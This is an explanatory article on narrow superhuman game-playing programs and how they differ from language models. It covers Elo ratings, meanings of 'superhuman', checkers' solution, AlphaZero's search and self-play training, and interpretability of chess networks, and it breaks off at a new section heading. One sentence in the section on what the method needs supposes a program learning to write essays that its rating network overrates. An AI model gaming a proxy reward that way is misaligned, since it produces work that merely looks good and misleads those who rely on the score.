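# Narrow superhuman game performance and general reasoning in language models

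## Game-playing programs, language models and what superhuman means

A chess engine is a program built to play chess. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and the same model can answer questions about chess, tax law and prime numbers. Both now outperform people at tasks people find very hard, but their strengths overlap little.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and two independent groups had confirmed it by the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). Understanding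 AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May, and that the company had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 more results at once a month later.

Language models of the same generation play chess like strong amateurs. The best of them in mid-November 2026 on chessbenchllm's public ranking, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Its rating, based on only 13 games, corresponds very roughly to 2132 on the scale of the International Chess Federation (FIDE). Stockfish, an engine that anyone can download for free, plays far better than that model or any human. When Google announced a chess contest between language models in August 2025, in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, it wrote that Stockfish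 and its own AlphaZero would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". The November 2026 ranking doesn't suggest that this has changed.

It is less clear how to interpret this contrast. As Understanding AI suggests, the ability that settled the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and a model that can prove great theorems may still struggle to plan a wedding. Judging this claim requires care with terms, especially "superhuman".

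### Games, engines and language models

A bounded game has fixed rules, a limited set of legal moves and a clear final result. Chess is the standard example. White has twenty legal first moves, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Planning a wedding is not a bounded game, because nobody can list the permitted moves and people may disagree about whether the result was a success.

Chess is also a game of perfect information: both players see the whole position at all times. In a game of imperfect information, such as poker, something stays hidden. Google DeepMind added poker to the public contest for language models in early 2026 to test how they handle risk and incomplete information, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Chess has a hidden-information variant, Kriegspiel, in which each player sees only their own pieces and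 an umpire rejects illegal moves. The distinction affects what a "best move" is. Every chess position has a definite value (win, draw or loss) if both sides play without error, and a best move preserves that value. In poker, a player who always bets with strong cards and never with weak ones reveals which they hold, so good play has to include some deliberate unpredictability.

An engine is a program built to play one game or a family of games. Given a chess position, Stockfish returns a move and a number that estimates how good the position is. Like most engines, it relies on search, examining possible continuations before choosing a move. Before it takes a pawn, for example, it examines the ways the opponent could recapture, its own replies to each of these, and so on. The number of positions grows quickly with each turn it looks ahead. If there are thirty legal moves at each turn, looking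 four turns ahead (two by each side) leads to 30⁴, or 810,000, positions. Deep Blue, the IBM machine of the 1990s, could examine about 100 million moves a second.

A language model such as Claude or Gemini is a neural network that its developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Given the moves 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, it will probably continue with 2... Nc6, because that reply follows those moves in many game records on the internet. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have also trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that lead to correct results) to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In chess, it might write that the knight can take on e5, that the queen then gives check on a5, and that the knight therefore has to wait, before giving its move. This resembles search and sometimes serves the same purpose.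 But an engine generates its continuations with code that contains the rules, while a reasoning model writes its continuations as text, which can include illegal moves.

A harness is the software around a model in a test. Google describes harnesses as the frameworks that connect a model to the game and enforce the rules. The chessbenchllm harness sends the model the position in a standard one-line code and as a text diagram, along with the moves so far, the opponent's last move and any reasoning the model wrote earlier. The model must answer with a single move, such as "e2e4". If the move is illegal, the model gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. A language model's chess score depends on the harness as well as the model. A harness that listed the legal moves would make the task easier, and one that let the model consult Stockfish would measure more than the model's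 own play.

On 10 February 1996 Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a game of regulation chess. Its opponent, Garry Kasparov, won three of the other five games, drew two and took the match, according to NPR's *A supercomputer beat a human chess champ 30 years ago*. An upgraded Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch, with two wins and three draws in six games. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of Go, a board game with vastly more positions than chess. In 2017 AlphaZero, which learned by self-play (games against itself), beat the chess program Stockfish after less than 24 hours of training spread over many processors, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023). Language models began playing chess later and at a much lower level. In August 2025 OpenAI's o3 won a tournament among eight of them, beating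 Grok 4 in a final where Grok 4 repeatedly lost its queen, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT beats Grok in AI chess final, Gemini finishes third*.

### What a rating can and cannot compare

Elo ratings measure playing strength in chess and are estimated from game results. FIDE adopted the system in 1970, and Arpad Elo gave the full account of it in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). The difference between two players' ratings gives each player's expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

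The formula is easiest to reach through odds, as Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, presents it. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should be ten times as likely to win as to lose. More generally, if players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, the odds in A's favour are 10^((Ra−Rb)/400) to 1. Turning the odds into an expected score for A gives

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb−Ra)/400))

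Under the Elo formula, two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, a lead of 200 raises it to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 10/11, or about 0.91.

Berg derives this curve from a simple model in which a player's form varies from game to game. Each performance is a random sample from a Gumbel distribution, a hump-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side. The distribution peaks at the player's rating and has a scale of 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. The better performance wins, and the difference between two such performances follows exactly the formula above. In this model, a player rated 2500 performs between 2229 and 3049 in 95% of games. The model is crude, since it gives every player the same spread and ignores drawn games, but Berg finds that it fits real results reasonably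 well.

After each game the rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K sets the largest possible adjustment. FIDE uses a K of 40 for newcomers and 10 for established players above 2400. *Thua sốc đối thủ kém 154 Elo* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ, describes a November 2026 game in which Magnus Carlsen, first in the world rankings, lost with the black pieces to Haik Martirosyan, who was rated 154 points lower. Carlsen's expected score in such a game is 0.71, so with a K of 10 he loses 7.1 rating points for the defeat and another 2.1 for the draw in the return game. The expected score has a definite meaning here because both players earned their ratings in the same population of human players. Carlsen should collect about 71 points over a hundred such games, and one upset is no evidence against that prediction.

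The same formula is often applied to engines. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts modern Stockfish at about 3653, a figure from the world of engine ratings. Carlsen's peak, in May 2014, was 2882. The gap is 771 points, and

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−771/400)) ≈ 1 / (1 + 0.0118) ≈ 0.988

Stockfish would score about 988 points in a thousand games. The formula does not distinguish between different ways of reaching that total, such as 988 wins and 12 losses or 976 wins and 24 draws.

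The number is only an illustration. Stockfish earned its rating against other engines and Carlsen earned his against other people, but ratings only compare players within the same pool, according to Lichess' help page *Chess rating systems*. This is because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every engine on an engine list would leave each prediction about a game between two engines unchanged, but it would raise Stockfish's expected score against Carlsen from 0.988 to above 0.999. Subtracting 500 points from every engine would lower that score to about 0.83. Games between engines cannot show which of these expected scores is right.

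An engine's rating also varies from list to list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) contains several tables from a group of volunteer testers. Stockfish 18 was rated 4093 on a list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and 3829 on a list for Chess324, a related variant. The engine Reckless was eight points ahead of Stockfish on the first list and seven behind on the second. If the formula is applied to these ratings and Carlsen's 2882, Stockfish would drop about 1 point in a thousand games against him by the first list and about 4 by the second, compared with 12 by Jacobs' figure. The two lists cover different variants of chess, and a rating is specific to the opponents and conditions used to measure it.

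A constant correction would not solve the problem, because a rating gap of the same size may also mean different things on the two scales. The grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman, in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, an online discussion, argues that gaps measured between computers overstate the gaps that would appear on the human scale. He suggests this may be because engine testers assign openings at random, whereas a weaker human can choose openings that tend to end in draws. Berg also found that underdogs scored somewhat better than the formula predicts in about 2.1 million games between people rated 2000 or more, while favourites scored better than predicted in nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900. These results don't show which way the formula would err when a strong engine plays a strong human.

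Common opponents can link two rating pools. chessbenchllm does this for language models by having them play engines with established Lichess ratings, including several versions of Maia, a neural network trained to play like humans of a given level. The site then uses survey data to convert Lichess ratings to FIDE ratings, and calls the result a rough approximation. Linking Stockfish's pool to Carlsen's would take a very large number of games between top engines and top humans, because a score close to 1 gives little information about the rating gap. The difference between scores of 0.988 and 0.999 is only a handful of half-points among hundreds of wins.

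Game engines are certainly stronger than human players. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, a paper mostly about the limits of AI, offers to bet its authors' life savings that AlphaZero would win a hundred games before all of humanity, playing together, won one. But there is no good answer to how much stronger engines are in human rating points.

### Four senses of superhuman

"Superhuman" most commonly means that a system scores better on average than the best humans on a stated task under stated conditions. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises a scale by Morris and colleagues that rates a system as competent at a task if it outperforms more than 50% of people, expert above 90%, virtuoso above 99%, and superhuman if it outperforms everyone. On this scale, AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but not competent at any other task.

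The meaning of "superhuman" depends heavily on the stated task, and the word is easily stretched from one task to all of them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) avoids this by reserving the term artificial superintelligence for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all domains of human interest. That excludes AlphaGo, and also AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) tries to define the general case exactly. Given a set of games and a representative human player, a general system counts as superhuman if it outperforms the player in at least one game, never does worse than the player in any, and never follows a strategy that human experts would judge to be below average. Stockfish fails if the set includes Go, which it cannot play. The language models of November 2026 fail if the set includes chess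 and the human is a master. The condition about expert judgement is openly subjective, but some such condition is needed for games like bargaining, in which the players' interests partly coincide and it is not obvious what beating humans would mean.

Perfect play is a much higher standard than superhuman play. A perfect player never makes a move that worsens the true value of its position. When Stockfish 19 was released in September 2026, its developers reported in the announcement that it gains up to 44 Elo points on Stockfish 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. In a game pair, the two programs play the same opening twice, swapping colours in between. A perfect player could not lose a pair, because each program gets one turn with any advantage the opening gives. So Stockfish 18, which no human could hope to beat, was making mistakes. Stockfish 19 presumably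 makes them too, since it also lost some of the pairs.

The perfect move is not always the most effective against people. According to Jacobs, young grandmasters now deliberately choose moves that engines rate as slightly inferior, because an opponent who has memorised the engine's preferences must then think without that preparation. Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu did this in a game at the 2024 Candidates Tournament and won.

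A third meaning is robustness, the ability to withstand every opponent, including one designed to find weaknesses. Being better on average does not guarantee it. Go programs stronger than any professional have lost to opponents trained only to make them fail. Chessbenchllm suggests that language models may have a similar problem at chess, and predicts that they would score below their ratings against humans, who are better than engines at finding a systematic weakness and exploiting it repeatedly. Even AlphaZero might be open to a trick, which the bet on its hundred wins expressly rules out. If the program always answers the same position with the same move, a patient human could collect its replies over many games and then play AlphaZero's own moves back at it, while learning almost nothing about chess. Ninety games would be enough to copy 45 moves by each side.

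The last meaning is superhuman skill-acquisition efficiency, the ability to become good at an unfamiliar task from less experience than a person needs. Game engines fall far short of this. The Stockfish developers trained the network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions. A person who studied one position a second for eight hours a day would need about 9,500 years to see a hundred billion. AlphaZero trained for less than a day, but it played millions of games in that time because many processors were playing at once.

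### A calculator, a tablebase and the solution of checkers

The differences between these meanings are clearest in systems that nobody would call intelligent. A pocket calculator is, on average, better at arithmetic than any human who ever lived. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes in passing that computers have long outperformed humans in very narrow domains such as floating-point arithmetic. The calculator is also nearly perfect within the digits of its display, though many simple models give 0.9999999 when one is divided by three and then multiplied by three. It has no opponent, but someone could defeat it by choosing numbers too long for the display or a calculation that accumulates rounding errors. It does not meet the standard of efficient learning, because its designers built in all of its skill and it learns nothing.

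An endgame tablebase, which is more closely related to a chess engine, is a lookup table that holds the true value of every position with few enough pieces on the board. By 2018 chess tablebases covered all positions with seven pieces or fewer, including kings, except those in which castling is still possible. Programmers build tablebases by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from positions in which the game is already over. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The program applies these two rules repeatedly until they mark no new positions, and the remaining positions are draws.

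Within its range a tablebase plays perfectly, although from a lost position it will still lose to another perfect player. Some of what it contains is beyond human ability. The corresponding tables for checkers, for example, include a ten-piece position in which the forced win takes 279 turns, counting both sides. A tablebase is useless for positions with more pieces than it covers, because it has no entries for them. It is also the opposite of an efficient learner, since it is built by going through every possible position in the endgame. Some tables, including the checkers ones, record only whether a position is won, lost or drawn, and not how far it is from the end of the game. A program that only chose "won" positions might never finish the game, so it also needs some search.

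Checkers, the 8 × 8 game also known as draughts, was the largest popular game to have been solved from its starting position by 2007. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Jonathan Schaeffer's program Chinook had already been tested for average superiority over human players, but the result was inconclusive. Marion Tinsley, the world champion, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He narrowly beat Chinook in 1992, withdrew from the rematch in 1994 because of illness, and died eight months later. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player, but nobody could say whether it was better than Tinsley had been. A proof would settle the matter in another way, because a program that plays perfectly cannot lose to any human, past or future.

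Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish three levels of solution. In an ultra-weakly solved game, mathematicians know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. On large Hex boards, for example, the first player wins with perfect play, but no one knows the winning strategy. A weakly solved game, such as checkers, has a known strategy that secures the result from the start of the game. A strongly solved game has a known value for every position that can arise.

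Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to tabulate, so the team worked both backward from the end of the game and forward from the opening. The backward work, called retrograde analysis, gave the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, compressed into 237 gigabytes. The tables for eight pieces had taken seven years, from 1989 to 1996, but when the team resumed in 2001, better computers repeated that work in a month. The forward search followed each line of play until it reached a position in the tables. This is easier in checkers because captures are compulsory and the board empties quickly.

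The forward search could skip almost all of the game's positions. To prove that Black can hold a draw, it had to consider every reply by White but needed only one adequate move for Black in each position that arose. A similar strategy for White then completed the proof that the game is a draw. Tournament checkers has about 300 three-move openings, but the team had to solve only 19 of them after applying this reasoning and discarding duplicates. The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, about one for every five million in the game.

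A computation of that length could contain mistakes, so the team checked its results for consistency and had parts of the work verified independently. It also argued that a single wrong value forty turns from the start would be extremely unlikely to change the final result, because the error would have to carry through every choice back to the starting position.

The resulting program is perfect in the sense that it never loses from the start of the game, with either colour, against anyone. This makes it as robust as a player can be, but does not guarantee the highest average score. The proof was built to establish a draw, so when an opponent blunders, the stored strategy may not contain the way to win. If it followed that strategy exactly, the program could draw games against weak players that Chinook, with its imperfect judgement, would have won. Chinook might well finish ahead of it in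 a tournament full of ordinary opponents. Neither program learned checkers from experience as a child does, and the proof came almost entirely from search, with very little knowledge of the game built in.

Chess, unlike checkers, has not been solved. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that it has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, roughly the square of the number for checkers, and expected it to remain unsolved for a long time without some new technology. Equally rated engines draw more often as their ratings rise, in up to 84% of games in Berg's data, which fits the common belief that perfect chess is a draw but does not prove it. Except in the endgame and in positions with a forced win or draw nearby, an engine has to choose among moves whose true value nobody knows.

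## How a program becomes superhuman at one game

A chess engine needs an estimate of how good a position is and a way to improve that estimate by looking ahead. Programmers wrote the estimate by hand for decades, but DeepMind's AlphaZero learned it by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave the program the rules of chess but no human games, openings or advice, and after four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

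### AlphaZero's network and search

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position as input and produces two outputs. The policy output, p, gives each move a probability. The value output, v, estimates the final result for the player to move, from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). In chess, the input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. One grid marks the squares of the player's own knights, for example, and others hold earlier positions and castling rights. The policy output has 4,672 entries, one for each of 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares. Few of these moves are legal in any one position, so the program uses the rules to set the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

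To choose a move, AlphaZero combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step, called a simulation, starts from the position on the board and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates the new position once. The program then adds the position to the tree and uses its value to update the average for every move along the path. For each move a from a position s, the tree stores the number of visits N(s,a), the average value Q(s,a) of the positions found beyond it, and the probability P(s,a) that the network originally gave it.

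On the way down the tree, the program needs a rule for deciding which move to follow. AlphaZero took its rule from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set it out, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s,a))

Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits.

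Suppose that c is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits, so that √ΣN is 10. Move A has an average value of 0.5, a probability of 0.2 and 80 visits. Move B has an average value of 0.4, a probability of 0.6 and 20 visits. Their scores are

A: 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 10/81 ≈ 0.54

B: 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10/21 ≈ 0.83

The search explores B next, although B's results have been worse. If A and B were the only legal moves and B's average stayed at 0.4, the search would visit B 56 times in a row before returning to A. If it found a strong continuation during those visits, B's average would rise and the search would keep visiting B. When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. During training, it instead chooses a move at random in proportion to the visits, which gives it more varied games to learn from.

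### Learning from self-play

The search usually prefers better moves than the network does, because it has looked at some of the consequences. AlphaZero's training makes use of this difference. The network starts with random weights, and the program plays both sides of each game, with 800 simulations for every move. For each position it stores the search probabilities π, which are each move's share of the visits, and the eventual result z. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

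l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. If the search in the example had stopped at 100 visits, π would be 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The network gave them 0.2 and 0.6, so the second term would be about 1.39. It would fall to about 0.50 if the two sets of probabilities matched. The last term penalises large weights to keep the network from fitting its training games too closely (its c is a different constant from the one in the search).

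Each adjustment to the network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to imitate. The opponent improves at the same pace because it is the same program. The only outside information is the rules, which determine which moves are legal and who has won.

Silver and colleagues also tested whether AlphaGo Zero would have learned better from human games. They trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, sequences of forced captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

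### How strong AlphaZero was

AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. According to the 2017 preprint, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, to generate the games and 64 newer TPUs to train the network (16 in the later journal article). Generating the games on just one of the 5,000 chips would have taken more than five years.

The computer science blog post *truth from zero* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish in the preprint's match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Each side had a fixed one minute per move, and Stockfish had only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes a longer match under conditions closer to those of engine tournaments, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move.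 AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its 57% score corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, compared with 100 in the earlier match. The hardware was still hard to compare, because Stockfish ran on ordinary processors and can't use TPUs.

AlphaZero's lead didn't last. Stockfish 11 was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero, and Stockfish's developers estimated that Stockfish 14 was at least 400 points ahead of a leading version from 2016.

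Much of this strength comes from the search. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated their final Go program at 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. They rated the same network at 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. That is slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 and far below the one that beat Lee Sedol. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program.

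### Stockfish, MuZero and the poker programs

Stockfish looks ahead by a different method, called alpha-beta search. It assumes that each side will choose its best move, so it takes the highest value available on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. It can skip many lines without changing the result. For example, if Stockfish has found a move that keeps the position level, and an alternative lets the opponent win a knight, it can reject the alternative without checking the opponent's other replies, because they could only make the alternative worse. It can skip the most lines when it examines the best moves first, so it uses shallow searches to order the moves for deeper ones. It also uses rules of thumb to search promising lines further and cut others short, which may occasionally make it miss something.

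The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat evaluated positions with a handwritten formula that added up points for material, mobility, king safety and other features. In 2020 the developers introduced a small neural network that can update its evaluation with little computation after each move, and in Stockfish 16.1 they removed the formula. The network has to be small because the search runs it so often. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second.

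In the 2018 match, AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish searched 60 million. AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Silver and colleagues suggest that a large network works well with AlphaZero's search partly because the search averages many evaluations, so the network's errors tend to cancel out, while alpha-beta search can carry the largest error back to the move it chooses.

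The strongest chess engine, Stockfish, still uses alpha-beta search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives computer chess ratings from April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. At those ratings, Stockfish would score about 77% against Leela. But part of its strength comes from Leela, because Stockfish's developers train its small evaluation network on positions scored by a Leela network, which learned through self-play.

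AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move. Its successor, MuZero, learns to predict the effects of moves instead. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained one part of the network to turn the board, or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers. Another part takes this list and a possible move and predicts the next list. The network computes its policy and value outputs from these lists, so the search can run without working out actual board positions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (Japanese chess), did slightly better at Go, and beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games.

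MuZero is trained to predict moves, results and points, which is only roughly the same as learning the rules. Its internal numbers don't have to describe a legal position. The games it trains on still follow the real rules, and the program receives the list of legal moves for the actual position on the board.

In poker, the value of a bet depends on which other hands the player would have bet with. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals in six-player games in 2019. Both programs worked out a basic strategy in advance through self-play, using a method called counterfactual regret minimisation, and refined it by search during the game.

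The regret for an action is how much better a player would have done by choosing it. A player who chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors and loses to paper scores −1. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. The method adds up these regrets over many games and plays each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. In the next game, it would play paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. If both players keep doing this, their average strategies approach an equal mixture of all three actions, which no opponent can exploit. In poker, the program tracks regrets at every decision and weights them by how likely the cards and the other players' actions are to lead there. The guarantee holds for two players whose interests are directly opposed but does not extend to six players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well is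 that it won.

### Strong chess without search

A program can choose chess moves without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these 15.3 billion evaluations. The largest network has 270 million parameters. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate without generating the opponent's replies.

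The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The ratings of the two groups may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Programs also play on in lost positions where humans often resign, which matters because the network was bad at finishing games. When many moves seemed certain to win, it could switch between plans and fail to win. The team therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in such positions, so the rating of 2895 includes a little search.

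The same team ran a tournament between programs, whose ratings are comparable only with one another.

| Program | How it chose its moves | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | policy output only | 1777 |
| AlphaZero | value output only | 1992 |
| AlphaZero | search, 400 simulations | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | policy output only | 2292 |
| Leela Chess Zero | value output only | 2418 |
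| Leela Chess Zero | search, 400 simulations | 2858 |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | predicted evaluations | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16 | search, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16 | search, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 |

With search, AlphaZero and Leela were each rated more than 400 Elo points higher than with the better of their network's two outputs alone. The transformer was rated 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish used to train it, so it would score about 8.5 out of 100 in a 100-game match against that version. Ruoss and colleagues couldn't say whether a larger network would close this gap.

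The transformer solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data, so it had not memorised its answers. It plays without search, but it learned from evaluations that Stockfish produced by searching. Producing them would have taken a single processor about 24 years. Leela's policy output likewise learned from the results of Leela's own searches. In both cases, the network learned to approximate the results of searches run in advance.

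### What the trained networks contain

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network, which had never seen a human game. They took about 100,000 positions and calculated a score for each concept, such as how safe the king was or whether a player had both bishops. They then tested whether a simple weighted sum of the network's internal numbers could predict these scores. It could do so for many concepts, often better than a weighted sum of the raw input could. Material mattered most to the network's evaluations early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later. Human players also learn to count pieces first, although AlphaZero did not repeat the history of human chess in general. (*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, from 2023, looked for concepts in AlphaZero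 that humans lack, and had four grandmasters study them.)

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that this method shows only a correlation. A network might contain information about king safety without using it to choose a move. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether its moves change.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's policy network looks ahead when it runs without search. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. The team gave it puzzles in which a player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again. They altered each puzzle slightly so that the original solution no longer worked, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered puzzle into the original. Copying the numbers for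 the square where the player's second move would land had a large effect on the network's choice of first move. In one of the middle layers, it would on average reduce a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%, while copying those for the most sensitive of the unrelated squares would reduce it only to about 37%.

The team also found a part of the network that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Finally, they trained a simple program to predict the player's later move from the network's internal numbers, and the program was right 92% of the time. Together these results are good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them.

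However, Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but also that this varies greatly with the position.

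Looking ahead does not always lead to the right move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's policy network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move appeared in a middle layer and disappeared before the final one. Most of these solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. The researchers traced this to a preference for safe play in the late layers, and they recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions by pushing the network against it. The preference is probably sensible on average, since most sacrifices are bad. It also helps explain why search adds so much, since Leela's full search would have given most of its visits to the right move in nearly all of these puzzles.

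### What the method needs

The method behind AlphaZero depends on an exact simulator, cheap repetition and an unambiguous result. Chess has all of these.

With an exact simulator, a program can work out the consequences of any move it considers, however far ahead. MuZero searches with a learned model that is only approximate. In Go, the model was good enough that searching a hundred times longer than in training still improved play. In the Atari games, the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues think was probably because the model was less accurate. MuZero still played these games well, even with a single simulation, so an inexact model can limit the benefit of search without preventing good play. A salary negotiation is harder to simulate, because nobody can write down how the other side will respond to an offer, and a model trained on past negotiations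 may be wrong about a new one.

The programs learn so slowly that they need trials they can repeat quickly and easily. Across the Atari games, MuZero's median score was about 20 times that of a human tester after 20 billion frames of each game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to learn from less data scored 7 times the human level after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. Few tasks outside a computer allow even 39 days of uninterrupted trial and error. A plant breeder gets one result per plot each year, so a breeder with 10,000 plots would need 4,400 years to run as many trials as AlphaZero played games of chess. A computer model of plant growth would make the trials faster, but it would not be exact, as a simulator of a game is.

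Even Go needed adjustment to give an unambiguous result. Human players stop when they agree who controls each area, and the scoring rules they use are not well defined if a game stops earlier. AlphaGo Zero's training therefore used a version of the rules that can score any final position mechanically. No such rules exist for scoring essays. A developer could train a second network to predict readers' ratings and use its predictions in place of wins and losses, but the program would then learn to write whatever that network rates highly, including essays it overrates.

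Formal mathematics is much closer to chess in these respects. A proof checker such as Lean computes exactly what remains to be proved after each step, attempts require only computing time, and a finished proof either passes or fails. But formal mathematics has no opponent that improves at the same rate as the program, so somebody has to supply problems of suitable difficulty.

### One method, many separate programs

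AlphaZero's method is more general than Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, which applied only to chess. DeepMind used the same algorithm and network design for chess, shogi and Go, changing little more than the amount of random exploration and the schedule for adjusting the weights. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 91% of its games against Elmo, the champion shogi program, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero at Go.

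Each game had its own separately trained network. The chess network takes an 8 × 8 board as input and selects from 4,672 moves, while the Go network takes a 19 × 19 board and selects from 362, so the chess network could not process a Go position. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a network trained for shogi or chess cannot play Go well. People also had to encode each new game's board, pieces and moves before training could begin.

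Training on one game did not give AlphaZero a head start on another. Chess and shogi are related, and a chess player who takes up shogi already knows what it means to attack two pieces at once or to trap a king. AlphaZero's shogi network started with random weights and learned these things again over 24 million games.

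## How well language models play chess and whether they track the board

AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, whereas one language model can attempt any game that people can write down. Language models learn common moves from game records on the internet. Many of these records use PGN, a text format that lists the players' names and ratings, the result and the numbered moves.

### Playing by completing a game record

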